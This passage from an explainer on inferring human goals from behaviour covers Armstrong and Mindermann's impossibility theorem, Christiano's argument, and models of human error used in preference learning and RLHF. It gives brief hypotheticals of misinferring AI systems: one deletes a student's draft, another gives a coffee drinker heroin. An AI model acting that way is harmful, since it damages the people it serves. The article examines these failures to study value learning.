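If each wrong choice counts as a loss of 1, the worst menu loses 2, and every menu is the worst in some row. The AI could toss a coin at each meal and lose 1 on average whichever menu was right, but it can't guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that generalises this result to regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one. Whatever an agent does when it knows nothing about the true reward function, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

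### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule is usually enough to get around impossibility results of this sort. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising finding is that it is not enough to work out goals from behaviour alone.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, but almost certainly no short program can print the record of a million coin tosses.

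Suppose the shortest program for any pair compatible with the dieter's full policy, over her whole life, is a million bits long. A few more instructions apply that pair's planner to its reward function, which yields the policy. A few others turn the policy into the creature without goals: "follow this policy whatever the rewards are, and set all rewards to zero." If the extra instructions total 200 bits, a program of at most 1,000,200 bits produces the creature without goals. Similar steps produce the cake-lover and the cake-hater. So even if the sensible explanation is the simplest compatible pair, it is at most 200 bits shorter than any of these.

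The reverse of the sensible explanation is even harder to rule out, because it differs from the original by two minus signs. The proof doesn't determine which of the two is longer, and a difference of a few bits can matter a great deal. In a common version of Occam's razor, each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, so one that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. But an instruction to choose the largest number is no shorter than an instruction to choose the smallest, so there is no obvious reason to expect the true explanation to be the shorter one.

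These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which short programs can carry out the small operations of applying, wrapping and flipping. Without this assumption, someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation of the dieter's behaviour, and choosing the simplest explanation would then select it. This wouldn't solve the problem, because the inventor would have to know the answer already. However, there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

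Armstrong and Mindermann also want to show more than a near tie. They think the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would select the wrong answer. In a talk about the result, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as an example of the simplest kind of explanation. The stronger claim is a conjecture, and they offer three considerations in its favour.

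The first is that human error is complicated. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors has to give the size of every such effect in every situation, whereas for the cake-lover and the creature without goals, the error is always zero.

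They also point out that people disagree about what counts as an error. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. Finally, thinkers have spent thousands of years looking for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

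The intricacy of human error does not by itself show that the sensible explanation contains information beyond what is in the policy, because the dieter's policy is intricate too. The disagreements are better evidence. If well-informed judges can see the same conduct and disagree about which acts were mistakes, the conduct may not determine the answer, though some of the judges may simply be wrong. The long search is weak evidence, since nobody has gone through the possible explanations in order of length. One could accept every proof and still believe that the sensible explanation is the shortest way to generate human behaviour, perhaps because brains really contain something like goals and a process that pursues them. Even then, its reverse would be nearly as short.

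| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some planner makes any reward function fit any policy | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs are about as simple as the simplest compatible pair | Proved for reasonable languages |
| A sensible pair and its reverse are about equally simple | Proved for reasonable languages |
| A sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjectured, with informal arguments |
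| Other measures of simplicity fail too | Proof sketched for two measures that count running time; otherwise argued |

Measures that count running time would not rule out all the degenerate pairs, because the creature without goals runs about as fast as the policy itself, since its planner never uses a reward. In his introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah cautions that the main proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Engineers use other methods to keep their models simple, and Shah thinks the result suggests, but does not prove, that those would fail too.

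### Asking the dieter

The natural next step is to ask her what she wants. Over her porridge she says she wants to lose weight, and at the party she says "I really shouldn't" but holds out her plate.

Her policy includes saying "I really shouldn't", so all five explanations can account for the remark. The rational cake-lover enjoys both saying it and eating the cake. The creature without goals has no purpose in saying it, just as it has none in chewing. The cake-hater who always errs says it despite preferring to keep quiet. Only the weak-willed seeker of health says it because it is true. If the AI asks whether she is sincere, her answer is another action it has to explain.

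The same difficulty arises when people stake money on their goals. Filipino smokers who staked money on quitting seemed to want to quit, but a rational person who liked both smoking and making deposits would have signed up too. We rule out the second explanation by assuming that people don't tie up their money for nothing, which is an excellent assumption but one that an observer has to bring to the evidence.

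Assistance games assume that the human knows her own reward function. Armstrong argued in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that because real people don't fit this assumption, a learner could "legitimately conclude" that either their revealed or their stated preferences are the true ones. Nothing in the design favours either conclusion. One learner could conclude that the dieter loves cake and is insincere about wanting to be thin, and another that she wants to be thin and eats cake by mistake.

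He gives other cases that "true preferences plus random noise" describes badly. People can be prejudiced without wanting to be. Young people don't want the preferences they should expect to have when they are old. An addict may say he wants to keep taking a drug, and act accordingly, although he would have wanted never to take it if he had not become addicted.

Armstrong proposes including *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences and decisions. The learner would start from the preferences that people's choices reveal and then subtract biases, counting something as a bias only if the person regarded it as one. The dieter's craving would count if she would rather not be moved by it. Meta-preferences can also conflict, as Armstrong shows with a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Offered apple or blueberry pie, he orders apple. When the waitress adds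 that there is also cherry, he says that in that case he'll have the blueberry. Most people would like their choices not to depend on options they reject. Yet a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy, is letting the largest slice influence his choice, and few people would want to correct him. Allowing this exception for good manners requires a still higher preference.

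The proposal better describes what an AI should look for, but the AI still has to recognise meta-preferences. People know their own meta-preferences imperfectly and reveal them largely by talking, so the AI needs to know which of the dieter's remarks are endorsements and which are small talk. Armstrong also worries that an AI could steer the answers by its choice of questions. He suggests using data it can't influence, such as the dieter's behaviour over the past year. But if the AI has to estimate what she would have said that year if asked, the choice of questions matters again.

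### Unlimited data and computing power

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without using a theorem about program length. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thinks this problem is still wide open, and would be very hard even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

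Christiano argues that an AI needs a model of the dieter's mistakes, or error model, to plan better than she does. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but an AI that planned her meals with a perfectly accurate model of her would copy her mistakes, serving porridge in the morning and cake in the afternoon. It needs the error model to know what to keep of her behaviour and what to throw out, which is why he calls that model "the main affair". The AI can't use predictive accuracy to check whether it has the right one, because several error models predict her behaviour equally well.

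Christiano doubts that a good error model will be easy to write. Existing ones tend to be very simple, such as assuming that people choose at random with a bias towards better actions. He thinks describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals might be as hard as modelling human behaviour completely. There may not even be a good answer to what a person without imperfections would do. If a scientist found a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, Christiano's best single guess is that it would be something like reproductive success, which is not what the dieter asked for help with. Cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thinks it more likely to show that the question was badly posed.

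He makes an exception for narrow tasks. When a person drives somewhere, her behaviour is close to rational and a simple model of her errors is close to right, so a system can learn what she is trying to do. He doesn't expect the same method to work for designing a city or running a company. These tasks have wide consequences, and they are where an AI that outperformed human experts would be most useful.

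Christiano's argument is less rigorous than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since he gives reasons to expect difficulty without proving it. But his argument doesn't depend on programming languages or on how simplicity is measured, so a flaw in the theorem's assumptions wouldn't undermine it.

### People read each other every day

An obvious objection is that ordinary people do what this reasoning suggests is impossible. The dieter's friends know that she wants to lose weight and struggles with cake. They largely agree about this, and they worked it out without knowing her complete policy.

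Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn by observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests two that designers could build into a system: that regret is bad, and that lying about one's values is similar to lying about facts. The first makes the dieter's misery on the way home from the party evidence that eating the cake was a mistake, and the second makes her remarks over breakfast evidence of what she wants.

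The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which one predicts something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for a program that plays Go. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong thinks that people read one another largely with evolved machinery for empathy, which seems simple only to those who have it. "Thor is angry" was an easy explanation of lightning for people who already understood anger, but anyone who had to define anger from scratch would find electromagnetism simpler.

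Armstrong also claims that saying a person has certain preferences is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. Veedrac, a commenter whose remarks had prompted the post, objected strongly. He argued that he does in fact prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, however many mathematical functions could represent his behaviour, just as some things are hotter than others even if people number temperatures so that hotter things get lower numbers. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not attribute specific preferences to people, but that it's enough if people can define their preferences with their own empathy and self-reflection.

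Veedrac has the stronger argument on whether preferences are real. A person can have particular goals even if her policy fits many reward functions. But his argument does not help a learner that has only her behaviour to go on. To use the fact that agony is bad for her, the learner would need evidence about what she feels, or an assumption linking her feelings to her behaviour.

### Looking inside the head

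Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to explore whether an AI should look at the brain to work out a person's goals. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He bets confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money and be judging his hand by the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing a big pot, which she expects to do because she trusts his confident manner. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call.

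If Alice were a computer program, an observer could learn from her code which explanation was right, which they can't learn from this one decision. One version of her estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But the observer would have to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really stands for that, and brains have no such labels.

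Watching Alice play other hands would also help, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. If she folded when she knew that Bob held the better cards, most people would conclude that she was playing for money. But they would be assuming that she has the same goal from one hand to the next and pursues it fairly competently, which is false under the degenerate explanations.

Complete knowledge of an agent's mechanism may not be enough to work out its goals either. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the outsider flips it back. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an unwelcome obligation. Or the switch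 might change which button it enjoys pressing. A commenter replied that biology could settle the question for a living creature, because if flipping the switch lowered the creature's evolutionary fitness, the switch had damaged it. A doctor might reason similarly. But contraception also lowers fitness, and few people consider it damage. Using fitness as the standard is itself a normative assumption.

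Human judgements are another source of information. People have written millions of them about who was weak-willed, who was lying and who made an honest mistake, and an AI could learn from these to predict what people would say about the dieter. To conclude that the dieter's behaviour is weakness of will, and not just that people would call it that, the AI has to assume that such judgements are roughly right, and it needs some way of choosing between them when they conflict. This one short assumption would cover many cases, so it is a more promising remedy than trying to list every human bias.

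The theorem establishes that a learner needs some assumptions, but not how many, which is still an open question. Another commenter on Armstrong's post thought a few obvious ones would be enough. He gave the example that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, although he could have stabbed himself. If people usually choose better than at random, this one decision is evidence against explanations like the cake-hater's, in which everyone always does what they least want. Armstrong answered that any particular wrong explanation is easy to exclude, but that there are a great many others, and anyone who kept adding constraints until only the right one was left would in effect have written it by hand. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and thought most of the explanations left after a few good tests might be harmless. Neither of them showed how many would be left. Armstrong said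 in the same discussion that he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not to abandon it.

Designers already make assumptions of this kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the theorem as one reason that demonstrations don't, in general, identify rewards robustly. Learning from people's ratings or comparisons also requires assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that designers of such methods have to assume some model of human preferences, whether or not they state it.

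### Does it matter if the predictions are the same?

In physics, it is reasonable to ignore the difference between two theories that make all the same predictions. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could separate this theory from Einstein's, and an engineer could use either to work out the path of a satellite. A sceptic might say that the difference between two explanations of the dieter can't matter either, if they agree about everything she will ever do.

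Preferences are different because an AI may use them for more than prediction. If it only has to predict how much cake people in the office will eat, any of the five explanations of the dieter's behaviour will do. If it chooses her meals, it needs to know which outcomes are good for her. That depends on her reward function, which differs between the five explanations.

A comment on the post illustrates this with a woman who drinks a lot of coffee and has never tried heroin. One AI might infer that she would prefer to drink less coffee but can't wake up without it, and help her to cut down. Another might reason that if she tried heroin, she would behave like someone who wanted it, conclude that her mistake is *not* taking it, and give her some. With a suitable account of her errors, each AI can predict her behaviour perfectly, so nothing she does will favour one account over the other.

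## How do preference-learning models allow for human error?

The designer of a preference-learning system has to supply a normative assumption about how people make mistakes. The simplest models treat mistakes as random. More elaborate ones describe particular weaknesses, such as impatience, or estimate a person's weaknesses from data.

### Random slips

Suppose a woman eats salad for lunch on nine days and a burger on the tenth. If she always chose what she most wanted, and her wants stayed the same, she could have eaten both only if she liked them equally. A learner that assumed perfect rationality would therefore draw a silly conclusion from a single burger. The usual remedy is to assume Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always. If R(a) is the reward of option a, the probability of choosing it is

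P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b)), summed over all options b,

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. If one option is better than another by 1 unit of reward, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. The formula also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which seems right, since people join the slower queue more often than they drive to the wrong airport. When a choice affects later ones, R(a) is the total reward the person can expect after choosing a.

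With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × R(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B)))).

Setting β to 1, which only fixes the units of reward, turns this into the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way of learning from comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes how it is used to train language models. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that differences in score predict people's choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Another method, direct preference optimisation, has no separate reward model but assumes the same relationship between choices and rewards.

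Suppose a woman wants to eat healthily, but passes a doughnut shop on her way to lunch and goes in nine times out of ten. The odds are nine to one, so exp(β × reward difference) = 9, and β × reward difference = ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of doughnuts. The reward difference could be 2.2 with a β of 1, or 22 with a β of 0.1, but no positive β gives the healthy meal the higher reward. Observing another thousand lunches would only make the estimate more precise. The model would also predict her behaviour very well, giving a 90% chance that she goes in tomorrow.

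Boltzmann rationality works when people choose a preferred option more often than a less preferred one. That is a reasonable assumption about someone who occasionally presses the wrong button. It fails for the doughnut eater because temptation pushes her in the same direction every day, and the formula allows only for errors that vary randomly around her goal.

### Impatience, described in advance

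A designer who knows which errors people tend to make can build them into the planner. The best-studied case is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. A common version divides the reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and when the thirtieth day arrives she changes her mind and takes the $100.

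The same reversal can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose the woman can reach a doughnut worth 10 in t steps, or a healthy meal worth 20 in t + 2 steps.

| Steps to the doughnut (t) | Doughnut, 10 / (1 + t) | Healthy meal, 20 / (3 + t) | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.50 | The meal |
| 3 | 2.50 | 3.33 | The meal |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | Neither |
| 0 | 10.00 | 6.67 | The doughnut |

Her preference flips at t = 1, which ordinary impatience wouldn't cause. If every reward lost a fifth of its value with each step, the meal would be worth 1.28 times as much as the doughnut at any distance, and she would walk past the shop.

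Her response to the flip depends on whether she expects it. Economists call her naive if she expects to keep weighing her options as she does now. A naive agent sets out for the meal, reaches the shop door and goes in. A sophisticated agent knows that she will give in at the door, so she takes another street.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built both naive and sophisticated agents into a program that infers preferences from walks across a small grid of streets. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is naive, heads for the café by the shortest route, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café to avoid the shop. If there were no longer route, she would go straight to the nearer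 doughnut shop, unless she liked the café enough to know that she could resist the doughnuts.

The program compares many possible walkers, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how randomly they act. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route and adjusts their probabilities accordingly. It infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

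False beliefs make it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. If Beth takes a longer route past a noodle shop that is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed, or she may prefer that route. Her walk fits both explanations, so the program has to consider both.

In one test, the walker ended up at the doughnut shop on two walks and at the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the same walks to 50 people, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café, which is not a clear majority given the margin of error of 7 points. But if people simply counted visits, nearly all of them should have chosen doughnuts, so the result is decent evidence that they don't.

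Other people explained single walks. A group of 120, who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café, rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. People without that background more often suggested that the walker hadn't known about the nearer branch, or preferred the doughnuts at the other one. The program's three most plausible explanations were the same as theirs. This shows that the program's interpretations of behaviour roughly match people's, but not that those interpretations are correct, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human opinion.

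The normative assumption here is that her undiscounted values, 20 for the meal and 10 for the doughnut, are her real ones, and that the extra appeal of whatever is close is a bias. Her route doesn't establish this, because she could also be finding out what she wants at the shop door, in which case the plan she made three steps earlier was wishful thinking. The smoker's deposit raised the same question of which wish should take priority, and this model is built to favour the wish formed at a distance.

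### Learning how someone plans

A designer who builds a specific bias into a preference-learning model may choose the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She misjudged how long the work would take, but a model that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant trying to help her could then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

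Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes in a map and a set of rewards and outputs a policy. Training either holds the rewards fixed and adjusts the network until it behaves like the person, or holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until they explain what the person did.

Without some starting assumptions, this procedure can't rule out reversed goals any more than the dieter's observer could. Shah and colleagues always assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the designers already know what the person wants in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To build in the assumption that the person is close to optimal, they first trained the network to imitate simulated agents that made no mistakes, then let it adapt to the person.

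The people in the experiment were simulated too. Twelve kinds of demonstrator moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some discounted hyperbolically, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the twelve kinds also acted with Boltzmann noise. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the rewards each method had inferred.

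| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with rewards known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much the normative assumption contributes. Without the near-optimal starting point, the network had the same data and was equally flexible, but the goals it inferred were almost worthless. Yet on new maps with the same rewards, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that had the near-optimal start. An engineer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was worse at inferring what the demonstrator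 wanted.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the imprecision of their network outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. When they replaced the network with an exact planning calculation and tested it on the optimal demonstrator, the inferred rewards were good enough to collect 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation averaged about 96% on the six demonstrators without noise but only about 48% on the six with it, while the planner learned from known rewards averaged 87% and 92%. An exact model works very well if it fits the person being observed, but designers can't choose to have only such people.

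The two further assumptions would lead a learner to different conclusions about the doughnut eater. A learner that assumes she is nearly optimal would take nine visits in ten as evidence that she likes doughnuts. A learner that knew what she wanted in other tasks could do better. If it had watched her put off exercise that she was known to want, it might have learned that she gives in to whatever is close. But this approach requires someone to know her goals in those tasks, and people may plan differently at the gym and at lunch.

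### Options that are hard to find

Some people miss a good option because they never thought of it. Boltzmann rationality can't represent this, because the probability it gives to an option depends only on how good the option is. For example, a walker who prefers an orange star to a blue one might take the orange star when the path to it is obvious, but settle for the blue one when the path winds through a maze, even though the orange star is no further away. The rewards and distances are the same in both cases, so the Boltzmann formula predicts the same choice.

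Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace random noise with a limited budget for thinking. In their model, a person searches for the best option step by step, stops when the budget runs out, and acts on the best answer so far. A learner estimates the budget along with the goal. It can test every budget up to twenty steps by running a single twenty-step search, because that search produces the results of all the shorter ones along the way.

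The first test of the budget model used simulated walkers in mazes, who looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. The model predicted 44% of the walkers' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, and it recovered their budgets almost perfectly. These conditions were ideal, since the walkers planned exactly as the model assumed.

The budget model's advantage nearly disappeared with real people. In human chess games, it predicted 44.17% of moves, while a rival model that varied how much players relied on calculation predicted 43.77%. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the budget model did about as well as the Boltzmann model. In chess, however, the estimated budgets rose with the strength of the player, the strength of the opponent and the time allowed for each move, as one would expect if they measured how much thinking people do.

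The normative assumption here is that missing an option that was hard to find is no evidence against wanting it. Jacob and colleagues also have to specify how people search, and in chess they supply the goal too, by assuming that everyone is trying to win. Under that assumption, a father who loses on purpose to please his daughter would appear unable to think two moves ahead. The model could be right about the doughnut eater if she buys doughnuts because she doesn't know about the salad bar round the corner. The best help would then be to point it out, and Jacob and colleagues suggest hints of this kind. But the model could be badly wrong if she knows about the salad bar and walks past it, because no search budget explains that choice.

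### When mistakes reveal more

Contrary to their expectations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person's preferences are often easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, provided that the learner knows how the irrational person goes wrong.

They describe biases as changes to the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)), summed over the possible next states s′.

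The value of a state s is the most that any action there can be expected to bring, counting both the immediate reward r and the value of the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces recognisable human weaknesses.

| Part | Change | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | The person sometimes picks a worse action | Boltzmann noise |
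| Probabilities P | She overrates the likeliest outcome, or the pleasant ones | Illusion of control, optimism |
| Reward r | Losses weigh more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards | Only the most intense moment counts | Neglect of duration |
| Discount factor γ | Later rewards shrink or disappear | Short-sightedness |

In one simulation, a driver has to merge into a lane of traffic, and the learner has to infer from her driving how much she cares about speed. A driver who looks far enough ahead merges between two cars whatever her preference, because that is the sensible thing to do. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if she cares a lot about speed, and merges if she cares less. With four possible settings of the driver's preferences, the learner gains practically no information about which is hers by watching a driver who plans seven steps ahead. It gains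 about one bit by watching a driver who plans only three steps ahead, as much as from a truthful answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question.

Boltzmann noise can be informative because the frequency of a person's mistakes shows how strong their preference is. A man who always takes the better of two drinks will order tea every time, whether he slightly prefers it to coffee or can't stand coffee. If he chooses with Boltzmann noise and β is 1, ordering tea 60% of the time means that its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and ordering it 90% of the time means that its reward is higher by about 2.2. Chan and colleagues proved that in some cases noisy choices identify the reward completely, while perfectly rational choices give no information about it.

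In twenty randomly generated environments, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made the simulated person's preferences easier to infer than a rational person's, given enough data. Many other settings made them harder to infer. The gains also depend on the learner having the right model of the person. A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise could do worse than one that ignored her behaviour altogether.

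An example from outside these simulations is Beth, who walks the long way to a café to avoid the doughnut shop. If doughnuts didn't tempt her, she would take the shortest route, which would show only that she likes the café best. Her detour also shows that doughnuts tempt her and that she would rather they didn't.

All of this assumes that r contains what the person wants and that every departure from the equation is a mistake. Loss aversion shows why that assumption matters. As Chan and colleagues point out, a person with rewards r who gives extra weight to losses behaves exactly like a perfectly rational person whose rewards already include that extra weight. A designer could therefore treat the person's dread of losing money either as an error to overrule or as something the person cares about.

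Chan and colleagues had good reason to simulate people, since researchers set the true rewards in a simulation and can check the inferred rewards against them. To run the same test on real people, researchers would first have to find out what those people want, and any mistaken assumption about their biases would distort both the inferred rewards and the standard used to judge them.

### Choices made without looking closely

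When people compare answers from a language model, their errors usually come from haste rather than temptation. Suppose one of two answers to a medical question is excellent except for a wrong dose in its fourth paragraph. A doctor would reject it, but ordinary readers who skim both answers and like both layouts might split evenly between them. The Bradley–Terry model would then rate the two answers as about equally good.

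In his 2026 paper on limited attention, Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. His model writes the log odds of a choice, ln(p / (1 − p)), as

log odds = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, β is the attention she gives to this comparison, and η is a default tendency, such as picking the first answer. The standard model uses the same β for every comparison, but here β can be high when an answer is obvious nonsense and close to zero when an answer gives the wrong dose.

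Uneven attention can turn a ranking upside down even if most people judge every pair correctly. Suppose that answer A is really worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and that people choose as follows:

| Comparison | Real difference | Share choosing the better answer | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| A against C | 2 | 60% | 0.4 |
| B against C | 1 | 88% | 2.0 |

A wins both of its comparisons. But under the Bradley–Terry model, log odds must add up, so if A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 2.0, A should beat C by 2.4, or 92% of the time. No set of scores can fit all three results. The best-fitting scores rank B highest, because its large win over C counts for more than its narrow loss to A. A language model trained on these scores would learn to write answers like B.

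Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the learner can recover only the sum η + β × Δ, where η is the default, β is attention and Δ is the difference between the options. A small result can mean a small difference or a large one that nobody noticed. Xing shows that if the defaults are free to vary, any ranking fits the data, so the learner again can't separate goals from errors. Even when the learner knows how much attention people paid, halving that attention quadruples the minimum number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better.

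Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After he removed ties and rarely compared pairs, about 15,000 votes on 32 models remained. The votes were more inconsistent with one another than chance would explain (p = 0.008), so no single score per model could have generated them. However, the misfit was small, and it could have arisen because the votes pool many people and many kinds of question. Someone might sensibly prefer one model for poetry and another for code.

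Response times can help, because people tend to take longer over close decisions. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but their response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. The bars were in plain view, though, whereas a reader who never notices a wrong dose has no reason to linger over it. Response times may therefore be better for identifying close decisions than for identifying differences people overlook.

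Xing's model is normative because its definition of Δ assumes that the judgement people would reach after considering everything relevant is what counts, and that their hurried choices matter only as evidence of that judgement. This assumption is easy to accept for drug doses but less obvious for jokes, where people may have no judgement beyond their quick reaction. To use the model, a designer still needs an independent way to tell which comparisons people attended to.

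### People who are still finding out

All the models so far assume that the person's way of choosing stays the same while the learner watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its example, someone new to a film service tries documentaries and other genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. Her early choices are experiments, and a service that treated them as her preferences would keep recommending documentaries she didn't enjoy.

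How much an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on how her choices settle over time. If she is a no-regret learner, the average amount she loses by not always picking her best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then work out her favourite by guessing whatever she chose last, but cannot reliably learn anything else. For example, if she watches only thrillers, she may like everything equally or hate everything except thrillers, and her viewing record would be the same in both cases.

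She might instead choose with Boltzmann noise according to her current opinion of each genre, with her opinions converging on the truth. The observer can then recover the strength of all her preferences from how often she picks each option. If she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, thrillers are better than comedies by ln 2, about 0.7, and comedies are better than documentaries by ln 3, about 1.1. Her early experiments distort these shares, but the distortion shrinks as she makes more choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero, as long as she has tried every option, the observer knows β and her opinions improve fast enough.

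They acknowledge that their Boltzmann viewer is not a realistic person with limited powers of thought, because she ends up knowing the exact value of every option. The method depends on the assumption that experience corrects mistakes, so later choices are better evidence of what someone wants than earlier ones. That is plausible for films but wrong for the smoker, who after twenty years of smoking every evening would look like someone who had tried the alternatives and found what she liked. Someone who becomes addicted may have chosen more in line with her goals before she had any experience.

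### What would reveal the doughnut eater's goal?

If the only evidence is that the doughnut eater goes into the shop nine times in ten, all of these models give little support to the conclusion that she wants the healthy meal. Most of them could infer this from additional evidence, but the kind of evidence required differs between models.

| Model | Evidence that she wants the healthy meal |
|---|---|
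| Boltzmann rationality | Choosing the meal more than half the time |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Setting out for the meal and stopping at the shop, or taking a detour to avoid it |
| Learned planner | Giving in to nearby temptations in tasks where the designers already know her goals |
| Search budget | Choosing the meal whenever it is easy to find |
| Limited attention | Choosing the meal when she has taken the time to compare the two |
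| Learning agent | Going into the shop less and less often as she gains experience |

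## What if the assumed model of human error is wrong?

Any model a designer chooses for the doughnut eater's errors will be partly wrong, because nobody has a complete theory of human error. Computer scientists use the term "misspecification" for this mismatch between the assumed model and how people really choose. Rohin Shah, introducing Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, pointed out that an incomplete model of human bias still does better than assuming people make no mistakes, and that designers can improve it as they notice failures. This plan works if a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct goals, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

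### More data, more confidence

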